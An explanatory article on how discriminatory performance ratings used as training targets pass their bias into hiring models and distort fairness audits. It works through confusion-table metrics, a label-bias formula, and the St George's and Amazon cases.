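# Biased performance ratings as targets for hiring models, and why fairness metrics computed on them mislead

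## What a hiring model predicts, and how a performance rating becomes its target

A hiring model is a statistical model that scores job applicants, usually to help an employer decide whom to interview or reject. Developers build many of these models from records of current employees, and the models give high scores to applicants who share what the successful employees have in common. The evidence that an employee is successful is often a manager's rating. If managers rated some groups unfairly, that unfairness carries over into the model. It also affects most of the calculations in a fairness audit, which checks a model's outputs for differences between groups, because those calculations treat the rating as the truth about who was good at the job.

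*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 3 million applicants who sent 4 million applications to positions that all used one vendor's algorithms. Of the applications from Black applicants, 25.87% went to positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants by US employment discrimination standards. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. These percentages are based on who passed the screening. To determine whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well, an auditor also needs some record of performance.

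### From current employees to a score

Suppose that an insurance company wants to screen applicants for its call centre, where 1,000 people already work. It collects each worker's latest annual rating, which a team manager gave on a scale from 1 to 5. It then gives each worker a label, Y, which is 1 ("good") for a rating of 4 or 5 and 0 ("not good") for anything lower. The rating behind these labels is the target variable, which is what the model learns to predict. Setting the cut-off at 5 instead would label fewer workers good and might well produce a different model, and the company can't tell from the data which cut-off is right.

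Next the developer needs facts about the same 1,000 people that the company could also get from a stranger who applies, such as application forms, test results or answers in a recorded interview. A learning algorithm looks for combinations of these facts, called features, that go with a label of 1. In the ideal case the resulting score equals the share of good labels among workers with the same features:

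r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

Here X stands for the features, and the upright bar means "given". *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, compares this function to a lookup table in which the row for a person's features shows how often people with those features had the good outcome. A thousand workers are far too few to fill every row, so the algorithm approximates the function. The developer usually leaves some workers, say 200, out of the training and checks how well their scores match their labels.

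The model computes a score R from each applicant's features. Applicants who score above a threshold advance (Ŷ = 1), and the rest do not (Ŷ = 0). If a wrong acceptance counts as much as a wrong rejection, a threshold of one half produces the fewest errors, measured against the labels. In hiring, the number of vacancies often determines the threshold instead.

Commercial products have followed the same steps. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a report from the nonprofit Upturn, described three then on the market, all of which relied on the employer's own labels of employee performance. Koru had existing staff fill in a personality survey, which gave several hundred data points per person, and compared the answers with indicators such as reviews, promotions or sales numbers. The traits that best separated high from low performers became a "fingerprint" for the job, and each applicant received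 a percentage for fit. Pymetrics used short computer games instead of a survey, including one that asked players to click on red dots but not green ones. The employer identified its top performers by its existing measures, and applicants who scored below its threshold were automatically rejected for that role. HireVue scored video interviews from 0 to 100, using data that included word choice, tone of voice and facial expression.

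### True performance and its label

The insurance company cares about ratings only because it wants people who will do the job well. True performance, written Y* to distinguish it from the label Y, is how well a person did or would do the job. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives job performance as an example of a Y* that nobody observes directly, and supervisors' reviews as the Y that a model predicts in its place.

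Turning "good employee" into something a model can predict takes judgment. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) imagine an employer who wants personable sales staff. Personableness is hard to measure, so the employer settles for sales figures, and "good employee" becomes "employee with high predicted sales". A call centre could choose calls per hour, complaints or length of stay. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019), which examined what assessment vendors had disclosed about their methods, treats the choice of target as a decision with its own risks and trade-offs. Performance ratings are attractive because they exist even for jobs with no output to count, and managers can consider things that a count leaves out. However, Rieke and Bogen cite a McKinsey figure that only 14 percent of executives believed they could identify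 the high and low performers at their companies.

Guerdan and colleagues divide the developer's work into a measurement step, which produces an estimate of Y* from the available records, and a prediction step, which trains a model to predict that estimate. The measurement step is easy to miss because a developer who uses the rating unchanged has already taken it, by assuming that Y* = Y. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people working with predictive models and found that 66 made the same assumption, treating the label and the target of interest as equivalent. The developer can't test this assumption on the 200 held-back workers, because their labels come from the same managers. A close match with those labels shows only that the model predicts ratings well. As Passi and Barocas point out, if the same process mislabels both the training data and the test data, nobody can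 tell when the model is making mistakes.

### What can be wrong with a label

The Oracle Test is a thought experiment for separating bad labels from bad predictions, which Guerdan and colleagues take from work on child welfare screening. It involves imagining a model that predicts every rating perfectly, then listing the worries that remain. Those worries must concern the rating itself or who has a rating.

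A label may measure the wrong thing. If the call centre's managers reward speed while the company needs complaints resolved, fast workers from any group will get better labels, even from a scrupulously fair manager. Such labels can still harm one group in particular. Obermeyer and colleagues documented a well-known medical case in which developers used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, and that choice introduced racial disparities in access to health resources.

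Disputes over biased ratings concern a different fault, discriminatory judgment, in which managers rate the right thing unfairly. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, uses the example of an employer who rates disabled workers lower than others who perform equally well. A model trained on those assessments cannot detect the error. Rieke and Bogen mention a less blatant version, in which a business rewards men for ambitious behaviour and punishes women for it.

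The call centre has ratings only for workers it hired, so the applicants it rejected have no label, and it cannot know how they would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Banks have it too, because they never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid the loan. Suppose the company used to turn away most older applicants, and the few it hired succeeded with different credentials from those of their younger colleagues. A model trained on that workforce is unlikely to give the older workers' credentials much weight, as Barocas and Selbst warned in their testimony, and this can happen even if every rating on file is fair.

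Real cases mix these faults. If a manager gives the best sales territories to men, the sales figures will understate what the women can do, even though no one rated their performance.

A lower average rating for one group does not by itself show that the labels are wrong. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, where accurate data describe a world with objectionable features. If the call centre trains one group of workers badly and their work suffers, fair ratings will be lower for that group. This may be an excellent reason to change the training, and a reason to hesitate before using the ratings to screen applicants, but the managers have recorded performance correctly. Prejudiced managers could produce the same gap in average ratings,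 so it is hard to establish how biased the ratings are.

### A finer classification

The technical literature cuts the problem up somewhat differently. Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of error, which they work out by drawing a diagram of how past decisions, recorded facts, outcomes and labels affect one another:

- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between Y* and Y. Wrong targets and discriminatory ratings both belong here.
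- Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for people who received a certain decision, such as a job offer.
- Selection bias arises when facts about people influenced those past decisions, so that some groups are over- or under-represented in the records.
- Intervention effects occur when the decision itself changes the outcome. A new hire who receives six weeks of training is no longer quite the person who applied.
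- Confounding occurs when something missing from the model's data influenced both the decision and the outcome, as when a friend inside the company helps an applicant get the job and then helps with the work.

All five can affect a hiring model, because hiring determines who has a performance record. Guerdan and colleagues call all of them "target variable bias." From here on, the term means only label error that differs between groups, so that equal performance is recorded unequally.

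The narrower meaning corresponds to one of the three patterns of measurement error that they describe. With uniform error, random noise disturbs everyone's rating alike, and a developer can still recover an unbiased estimate of true performance. With class-dependent error, managers misjudge good and bad workers at different rates, though without regard to group; they might overlook one good worker in ten everywhere and never overpraise a bad one. Group-dependent error is what discriminatory judgment produces. Managers might overlook one good worker in ten in group a and three in ten in group b. Recording a good worker as not good is called marking down, and in symbols the unequal treatment is

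P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, G = a) ≠ P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, G = b)

where G is the person's group. In the example the two sides are 0.1 and 0.3. An employer who has only the ratings cannot calculate either number, since Y* appears in both.

### The rating as legal evidence

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, posted in 2014 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, Barocas and Selbst asked how US law would treat a model that discriminates without anyone intending it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers disparate impact, where an employment practice looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job related and consistent with business necessity.

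To show job-relatedness for that defence, an employer can offer data under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures showing that a procedure predicts important elements of job performance or correlates significantly with them. A model trained on ratings will normally correlate with ratings, so a discriminatory model may pass a validation study that also uses ratings as its measure of performance. Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless" the model's use unless someone has a practical way to show that the correlations are spurious, even where the correlations reflect past prejudice or flaws in the data. They also saw no obvious way, in many cases, to clean historical records of past discrimination.

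In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst said that existing law could in theory handle faulty models more easily than accurate ones that exploit real differences between groups. But a plaintiff still has to show that the model is faulty, and when the ratings are biased, the model will tend to look as if it works on the employer's own data.

### The confusion table and the fairness metrics

An auditor who wants to compare a model's errors across groups starts with a confusion table, which counts how many workers have each combination of model decision and label. Suppose the insurance company tests its model on 200 workers who were not in the training data, 100 from each group.

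| | Group a, good label | Group a, not-good label | Group b, good label | Group b, not-good label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model selects | 40 | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| Model rejects | 10 | 40 | 6 | 56 |

A selected worker with a good label is a true positive (TP), and a selected worker with a not-good label is a false positive (FP). Rejected workers are false negatives (FN) if their label is good and true negatives (TN) if it is not. Two rates summarise the table for a group:

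- The true positive rate is the share of people with good labels whom the model selects: TP / (TP + FN), or P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1).
- The false positive rate is the share of people with not-good labels whom the model selects: FP / (FP + TN), or P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0).

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics. The five used most in arguments about ratings each require some quantity to be equal across groups.

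- Selection rate parity, also called demographic parity, holds when the model selects the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).
- Equal opportunity holds when the model selects people with good labels equally often in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).
- Equalized odds holds when both the true positive rate and the false positive rate are the same in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0.
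- Predictive parity holds when the same share of the people selected from each group have good labels: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b).
- Calibration by group holds when a given score goes with the same rate of good labels in each group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = b), for every score r.

In the call centre's table, the true positive rate is 0.8 for both groups (40/50 for group a and 24/30 for group b), and the false positive rate is 0.2 for both (10/50 and 14/70). The model therefore satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. It violates selection rate parity, because it selects 50% of group a and only 38% of group b. Auditors often accept approximate parity. *Classification* mentions a version that accepts a ratio of at least 0.8, which some writers connect with the "80 percent rule" in US discrimination law, but the ratio here is 0.76. The model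 also fails predictive parity, because 80% of those selected from group a have good labels (40 of 50), compared with 63% in group b (24 of 38).

The metrics disagree because half of group a has good labels and only 30% of group b does. If p is the share of a group with good labels, the group's selection rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. The share of good labels among those selected is TPR × p divided by the selection rate. With TPR fixed at 0.8 and FPR at 0.2, both results change with p. This conflict would arise even if every label were correct, so an auditor who finds one metric satisfied and another violated has not necessarily found an error in the labels.

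Checking calibration by group requires the scores themselves, which the table doesn't show. If seven in ten workers with a score of 0.7 have good labels in group a, the same should be true in group b. *Classification* also requires this shared rate to equal the score, but scores that meet the looser definition can be renamed to meet the stricter one. Ordinary training tends to produce calibration by group without anyone aiming for it, at least when the features include a person's group or allow the algorithm to infer it.

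Selection rate parity is the only one of the five metrics whose formula does not use Y. An auditor can compute selection rates for all applicants from their groups and the model's decisions. The other four metrics need a label for each person, and usually only people whom the company hired have one. That label is Y, the manager's verdict, because no one has data on Y*. When the call centre finds equal true positive rates of 0.8, those rates describe workers whom managers rated good, who may not be the workers who did the job well.

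## How a model learns the discrimination in its ratings

Leaving gender and race out of a hiring model's inputs usually doesn't protect against biased ratings, because other facts on an application carry much of the same information.

Go back to the call centre's ratings before the company turned them into "good" and "not good". Each rating Y is the worker's true performance plus an error B:

Y = Y* + B

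Under target variable bias, the average error differs between groups. Say managers rate men 0.25 points too high on average and women 0.25 points too low. The application form asks about hobbies but not gender. Nine in ten workers who listed rugby are men, and nine in ten who listed netball are women. Both sets of workers do the job equally well, and fair ratings would average 3.5 for each.

The rugby players' actual ratings average 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.25, or 3.7, and the same calculation gives 3.3 for the netball players. A model that learns the average rating for each hobby therefore gives rugby players a 0.4-point advantage over netball players, although neither sport has any bearing on the work. It also lowers the predicted rating of a man who lists netball and raises that of a woman who lists rugby.

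Training keeps this pattern because a model that scored everyone 3.5 would fit the ratings less closely. If each hobby had the same mix of men and women, the managers' errors would shift every score equally and leave the ranking of applicants unchanged.

### How much of the bias gets through

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) derive a formula for the bias that a model inherits. They adapt their measure of bias from correspondence studies, field experiments in which researchers send out matched applications that differ in a protected trait. In one of the first, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers applications that were identical except for the name. Applications with names such as Lakisha and Jamal received significantly fewer callbacks than those with names such as Emily and Greg.

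The same test works on a model. A researcher rewrites each application X so that the applicant appears to be a man, T(X, m), and again so that the applicant appears to be a woman, T(X, f). The bias of a model h is the average difference between the two scores:

bias(h) = E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))]

Here E means the average over applicants. The formula, Proposition 2 of the paper, concerns a model that predicts the biased label as well as its inputs allow. Write ν for that model's scores and μ for the scores it would give if it had learned from true performance instead. Write π for the probability, given the same inputs, that the applicant is a man. Then

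bias(ν) = bias(μ) + (E[B | G = m] − E[B | G = f]) × E[π(T(X, m)) − π(T(X, f))]

The bias inherited from the labels equals the gap between the two groups' average errors, multiplied by how much the inputs reveal about a person's group. In the call centre, the gap in errors is 0.5. Changing netball to rugby on a form raises the probability that the applicant is a man from 0.1 to 0.9, a difference of 0.8. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.8 gives the 0.4 points found above. The remaining term, bias(μ), is any bias the model would have even with perfect labels.

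For people with the same inputs, the expected error is a weighted average of the men's average error and the women's, with weight π on the men's. Subtracting the female version's score from the male version's gives the formula.

The result assumes that, within each gender, the error is unrelated to a person's other features. This assumption fails if managers mark down only mothers, or only women who speak bluntly. Isley and colleagues argue that the qualitative lesson holds more widely, but the exact multiplication would not.

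### An experiment with a known bias

To test the formula, Isley and colleagues used 1,112 applications to a large master's program in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, and most applicants received between 10 and 17. They treated these scores as the truth, then created biased labels by adding a random amount, averaging b points, to every man's score and subtracting a similar amount from every woman's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so the largest setting raised men's scores relative to women's by 5 points on average.

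The models received the applications as text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a document's content. Each applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts became about 1,000 numbers. The researchers added some structured data but left out gender and other explicit demographic facts. A simple model could still recover gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, which means that, given a randomly chosen man and woman, it would tell which was which 99.6% of the time.

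For the correspondence test, language models rewrote the applications, swapping pronouns, titles, family terms and the names of single-sex organisations. Each applicant also received the name of a past applicant of the appropriate gender from the same country. Switching from the female to the male version raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by an average of 91.2 percentage points. More than nine-tenths of any bias in the labels should therefore pass into the scores, and the measured bias matched the formula almost perfectly.

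They then imagined a program that admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score. As the advantage for men grew, the share of women admitted fell steeply, and at b = 2.5 it was effectively zero. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women. A gap in average scores can have such a large effect because a competitive program admits only from the top of the ranking.

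The researchers added the bias, so they knew its exact size and could compare each model's choices with the original scores. An employer doesn't know exactly how biased its ratings are and has no scores from before the bias to compare with. The 5-point gap is very large for a scale on which most people fall within 7 points of each other, so the disappearance of women from the class is an extreme result and shouldn't be expected with ordinary ratings.

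Several details of the experiment bear on how a developer might try to detect inherited bias, and none is encouraging.

When the models were trained on the original scores, with no bias added, they favoured the female version of an application by 0.67 points. By the formula, a label bias of about 0.73 points in favour of men would cancel this out, and the correspondence test would then show no bias.

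Replacing names with placeholders and making pronouns neutral did not solve the problem either. A model could still predict gender from subtler patterns in the writing, with an AUC of 81.2%. A model given only redacted text can still reproduce the bias in its labels, even though it automatically passes the correspondence test because the male and female versions of each document become identical.

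Accuracy was misleading too, because a developer who had only the biased scores would have chosen the wrong model. The models with text embeddings predicted the biased scores better than a model limited to criteria that admissions officers considered relevant, but predicted the true scores worse.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-documented early case comes from a London medical school and involved no machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's and an admissions assessor there, began writing a program to take over the first screening of applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants at this stage based on the written application alone, and about 70% of those who passed later received an offer. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues made their choices, then wrote rules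 to mimic them. He hoped to save time and treat applicants more consistently.

In 1979 the school ran the program alongside its human assessors. Its results correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening. The application form did not record race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and it deducted three points on average for being a woman.

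Two senior lecturers, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, reported the program in December 1986 to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The Commission's inquiry found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, and concluded that as many as 60 applicants a year might have missed an interview because of their sex or racial origin. In their *British Medical Journal* editorial *A blot on the profession* (1988, reproduced in the AI Incident Database), Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting" what the selectors already did.

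Unlike the call centre's model, the St George's program used race and sex as directly as the form allowed, and its target was the selectors' opinion of applicants rather than a record of how students later performed. But the way the school checked its program is relevant to the call centre too. The school took agreement with the selectors as proof of quality, and a program that left out their prejudice would have agreed with them less. When staff later questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that they came from data on previous admissions and would have only a marginal effect.

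The commission could find the discrimination at St George's because the rules were written down. As John Wrench pointed out in Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks's *Access of ethnic minorities to higher education in Britain* (1993), admission statistics alone seldom establish whether a gap comes from prejudice, and St George's was a rare case where investigators could prove it. A model built on 1,000 embedding numbers has no line that takes 15 points off for a foreign name, so investigators would have no such rule to find.

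### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's experiment was closer to the models developers build today. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, describes a team that began work in 2014 on software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of past candidates' résumés, most of which came from men.

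By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not rating men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure that they would not discriminate using other terms. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

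The usual explanation is that the models reproduced the bias in past hiring. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that software that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. Presumably few of Amazon's engineers had attended the women's colleges, so naming one on a résumé counted against an applicant.

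Isley and colleagues offer another explanation, omitted variable bias. Suppose the call centre's ratings are perfectly fair, previous sales experience helps people do the job, and more of the men have it, but the form doesn't ask about it. Rugby will then predict a better rating, because it suggests that the applicant is a man, and men are more likely to have sales experience. A woman who has sold insurance for ten years still loses points for netball. Omitted variable bias is the term bias(μ) in the formula, and the researchers also use it to explain why their admissions models favoured women by 0.67 points. That bias almost vanished when they gave the models a broader set of features, including facts about past academic performance that the embeddings captured poorly.

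Both explanations predict a penalty on "women's", so the penalty can't settle which was right. Dastin's report doesn't specify what outcome the models were trained to predict, so nobody outside Amazon can check whether the labels were biased. The tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. It was evidently missing much of what mattered for the work, which fits the second explanation, but its labels could have been biased as well.

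The distinction matters because richer data about applicants can correct omitted variable bias but may worsen the effect of biased labels. The added data may reveal gender more clearly, which would let the model learn more of the bias in the labels.

### Who gets rated next

Once an employer uses a model to hire, the model's choices determine who will have ratings to train the next model on. At the call centre, fewer netball players now get jobs. The same managers again rate the women among the new recruits too low, so the next model learns the same pattern from the new ratings.

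The penalty does not have to grow with each round. If the model selects people only on what is in their forms, nine in ten of the netball players it hires will still be women, and the penalty will stay at 0.4 points. It would grow if something else changed, for instance if managers became harsher towards women as women became rarer in the office. But the evidence that could correct the model does shrink. If new managers rated everyone fairly, their ratings could undo the penalty only to the extent that the company still hired people who list netball. In the most extreme setting of the admissions experiment, almost no women are admitted, so the next class would provide almost no new information about women.

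The company also sees only some of the model's mistakes. It may notice when someone the model scored too high does poor work, but rejected applicants have no ratings, so the company never learns which of them the model scored too low.

St George's had an accidental exception to this, because some applicants entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results arrive. Younge (1995) reported in *Figure it out* that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants came through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasians. These students had earned the grades, and their presence made the student body look well mixed, which helped to hide the program's discrimination. Burke and Collier surveyed the names of students who took their final examinations from 1982 to 1984 and found that 12% of the names at St George's were non-European, against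 5% at Westminster Medical School. Employers rarely receive a later, independent result, such as exam grades, for the people their models rejected.

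## What a biased rating does to each fairness metric

An employer with no such independent result has to audit its model against managers' ratings. Whether the model passes then depends on which metric the auditor uses and which workers the managers marked down. Two small invented workforces cover most of the possibilities. In both, the managers' only error is to give poor ratings to some of the women who do the job well. Every worker has a rating, so the selective labels problem doesn't arise.

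### A copying model and an accurate one

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women work at the call centre, and 500 of each do the job well. The managers mark down 150 of the women who do it well, so 500 men and 350 women have good labels.

The table compares two models. The copying model reproduces every rating and selects 500 men and 350 women. The accurate model selects everyone who does the job well, 500 men and 500 women. No real model does either perfectly, but the extremes keep the arithmetic simple. Each cell gives the figure for men and then for women. Predictive value, which predictive parity compares, is the share of selected people who are good.

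| Men / women | Copying model, on ratings | Copying model, in truth | Accurate model, on ratings | Accurate model, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% / 35% | 50% / 35% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| True positive rate | 100% / 100% | 100% / 70% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 23% | 0% / 0% |
| Predictive value | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 70% | 100% / 100% |

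Measured against the ratings, the copying model satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity perfectly. But it rejects 150 of the 500 women who actually perform well, or 30%, and no men who perform well.

The accurate model makes no mistakes, but 150 of the women it selects are labeled not good, so the auditor counts them as false positives. Since 650 women have that label, the false positive rate is 23% for women and zero for men. Only 350 of the 500 selected women are labeled good, so the predictive value is 70% for women and 100% for men. Both figures suggest that the model's threshold is too low for women. An employer who relied on these figures might raise it, and would then reject women who are good.

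Both models satisfy equal opportunity, so this metric doesn't reveal the problem with the copying model, though it also doesn't wrongly flag the accurate one. Selection rate parity gives the right result for both models here, but only because equal numbers of men and women do the job well, which the company can't see from its ratings.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. One advantage they cite is that a perfect prediction, Ŷ = Y, always satisfies both metrics, whereas selection rate parity can rule it out if outcomes differ between groups. They assume Y is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. If Y is instead a biased rating, a model that perfectly reproduces the managers' prejudice also satisfies both metrics.

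*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an experiment in which models that looked unbiased by the usual metrics had a 10-point disparity after researchers corrected the bias in the test labels.

### The same table from honest ratings

Hardt and colleagues call their metrics "oblivious" because an auditor computes them from labels, groups and predictions alone. An auditor using the ratings would get exactly the same figures at another call centre where every rating was right and only 350 of the 1,000 women did the job well. There, the model that copies the ratings would make no errors, and a model that selected 500 women really would be favouring them.

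Hardt and colleagues proved a related limit. They constructed two situations, one where the best score uses something like the language a person speaks at home and another where it uses something like income. The labels, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both, so an oblivious test must give the same result for each.

In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018) met the same difficulty when they planted label bias in records of about 130,000 people. Each record gave a person's likelihood of signing up for a state agency's services. The researchers labelled white people positive at a likelihood of 0.3 or more and Black people only at 0.7 or more, then trained models and computed six metrics against those labels. In one version of the data, they first made the groups alike by keeping only white people and assigning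 race at random, and the metrics detected the planted bias. In the original data, 54% of white people and 12% of Black people had a likelihood of at least 0.5. The metrics showed significant bias in that data before any was planted, and most of them barely changed afterwards.

### Correcting the confusion table

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) works out how marking down changes each metric. It studies risk scores for criminal defendants, where the label is a new arrest and the true outcome is a new offence. The same algebra applies to performance ratings, with good workers who get bad ratings in place of people who reoffend without being arrested.

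Within one group, let m₁ be the number of marked-down good workers whom the model selects, and m₀ the number whom it rejects. The auditor has counted the m₁ workers as false positives, although they are true positives, and the m₀ workers as true negatives, although they are false negatives. Moving them to the right cells gives the true metrics:

| | On the ratings | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | the same |
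| Predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | (TP + m₁) / (TP + FP) |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | (TP + m₁) / (TP + FN + m₁ + m₀) |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | (FP − m₁) / (FP + TN − m₁ − m₀) |

For the women in the example, the copying model has m₁ = 0 and m₀ = 150, and the accurate model has m₁ = 150 and m₀ = 0.

Correcting predictive value only adds to the numerator, so the value computed from the ratings is never higher than the true one. If an auditor finds a lower predictive value for women, marking down could explain some or all of the gap. The true and false positive rates computed from the ratings can be too high or too low, depending on how the marked-down workers divide between m₁ and m₀. An employer with only the ratings knows neither m₁ nor m₀, but Fogliato and colleagues derive bounds on the true metrics for any assumed total number of marked-down workers.

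### Marking down at random

The copying model is an extreme case because it matches every rating. An ordinary model must give the same score to everyone with the same features.

Suppose the form divides people into strong and middling candidates, with 500 of each among the men and 500 of each among the women. For both men and women, 80% of strong candidates and 60% of middling ones do the job well. Managers give bad ratings to 30% of the women who do the job well, chosen at random. The model can infer gender from other details on the form, so it learns the share of good ratings for each of the four combinations of gender and candidate strength. It selects anyone whose predicted chance of a good rating is above 50%.

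| | Strong men | Middling men | Strong women | Middling women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Do the job well | 400 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Have a good rating | 400 | 300 | 280 | 210 |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Model's decision | select | select | select | reject |

The model selects all the men but only the strong women. With fair ratings, it would have selected everyone. The audit gives these results:

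| | Men | Women, on ratings | Women, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 57% (280 of 490) | 57% (400 of 700) |
| False positive rate | 100% | 43% (220 of 510) | 33% (100 of 300) |
| Predictive value | 70% | 56% (280 of 500) | 80% (400 of 500) |

Biased ratings reverse the gap in predictive value between women and men. According to the ratings, 56% of selected women are good performers, compared with 70% of selected men. An auditor would normally take this as a sign that the model holds women to a lower standard. In fact, 80% of the selected women are good performers, compared with 70% of the selected men, because women had to be strong to be selected and men did not.

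The false positive rate for women is too high when computed on the ratings because the 510 women labelled not good include 210 good workers whom the managers marked down. The model selects 120 of these 210 women, and 100 of the 300 who do the job badly. If managers mark down good workers at random, the same thing will happen with any model that selects good workers more often than bad ones. A model whose true error rates are equal for men and women will therefore seem lenient towards women.

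In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study this kind of random marking down, which they say could come from a biased hiring manager's scores. They show that requiring equalized odds on such labels rules out the model that is best on the true labels. The accurate model from the previous example is a simple case, since its 23% false positive rate makes it fail equalized odds. Bringing that rate down to zero would require rejecting the 150 marked-down women, and a model that can't tell them apart from other good women would have to reject some of the others too.

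The true positive rate for women is 57% on either basis, so an equal opportunity audit correctly finds a large gap between women and men.

The effect on decisions depends heavily on what share of the good women the managers mark down. If they mark down 10%, middling women score 0.54 and the model still selects everyone. The auditor would find a predictive value of 63% for women and 70% for men, and might conclude that a model that turns nobody away is favouring women. If the managers mark down more than one in six good women, middling women score below one half and the model rejects all of them. Above 37.5%, strong women also score below one half, and the model rejects every woman. Blum and Stangl describe the same outcome, which occurs when not-good labels outnumber good ones even among the people whom the best model would select.

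Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, found a similar effect when they lowered the recorded repayment probabilities of Black borrowers in a set of credit scores. A lender that only maximised its returns would have rejected all Black applicants at fairly low levels of bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that flipping good labels in a disadvantaged group strongly affects its true positive rate, and that label bias harms fairness considerably more than underrepresenting the group in the data.

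The harm can be greater when vacancies are limited. If the call centre had 1,000 vacancies and filled them in order of score, it would take the middling men, at 0.60, ahead of the strong women, at 0.56, and hire no women. It would get 700 good workers, compared with 800 if it took the strong candidates of both sexes.

### When equal opportunity can be trusted

The equal opportunity figures were correct when women were marked down at random but wrong for the copying model, because only the copying model's decisions were related to which good women received a bad rating.

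The true positive rate on the ratings covers only people with good labels. If managers never give a poor worker a good rating, all of these people do the job well, so adding Y* = 1 to the condition changes nothing:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1, Y = 1, G = b)

Suppose also that, within the group, marking down is unrelated to the prediction once true performance is fixed. Then knowing that a good worker escaped marking down says nothing about whether the model selects her, and Y = 1 can come out of the condition:

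P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1, Y = 1, G = b) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1, G = b)

The right-hand side is the true positive rate measured against actual performance. When good women are marked down at random, the 490 with good labels are a representative sample of all 700, and the model selects 57% of both groups. The copying model violates the condition completely, because it selects all 350 good women who have good ratings and none of the 150 who don't.

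The true rate at which a model misses good women is the weighted average of its miss rates for those who were rated good and those who were marked down. The copying model misses none of the 350 rated good and all of the 150 marked down, so its true miss rate is 30%. The audit counts only the 350, so the miss rate it measures is 0%. Fogliato and colleagues show that the observed and true miss rates agree exactly when the model misses marked-down people as often as people with good ratings. If it misses marked-down people more often, the audit understates the true miss rate.

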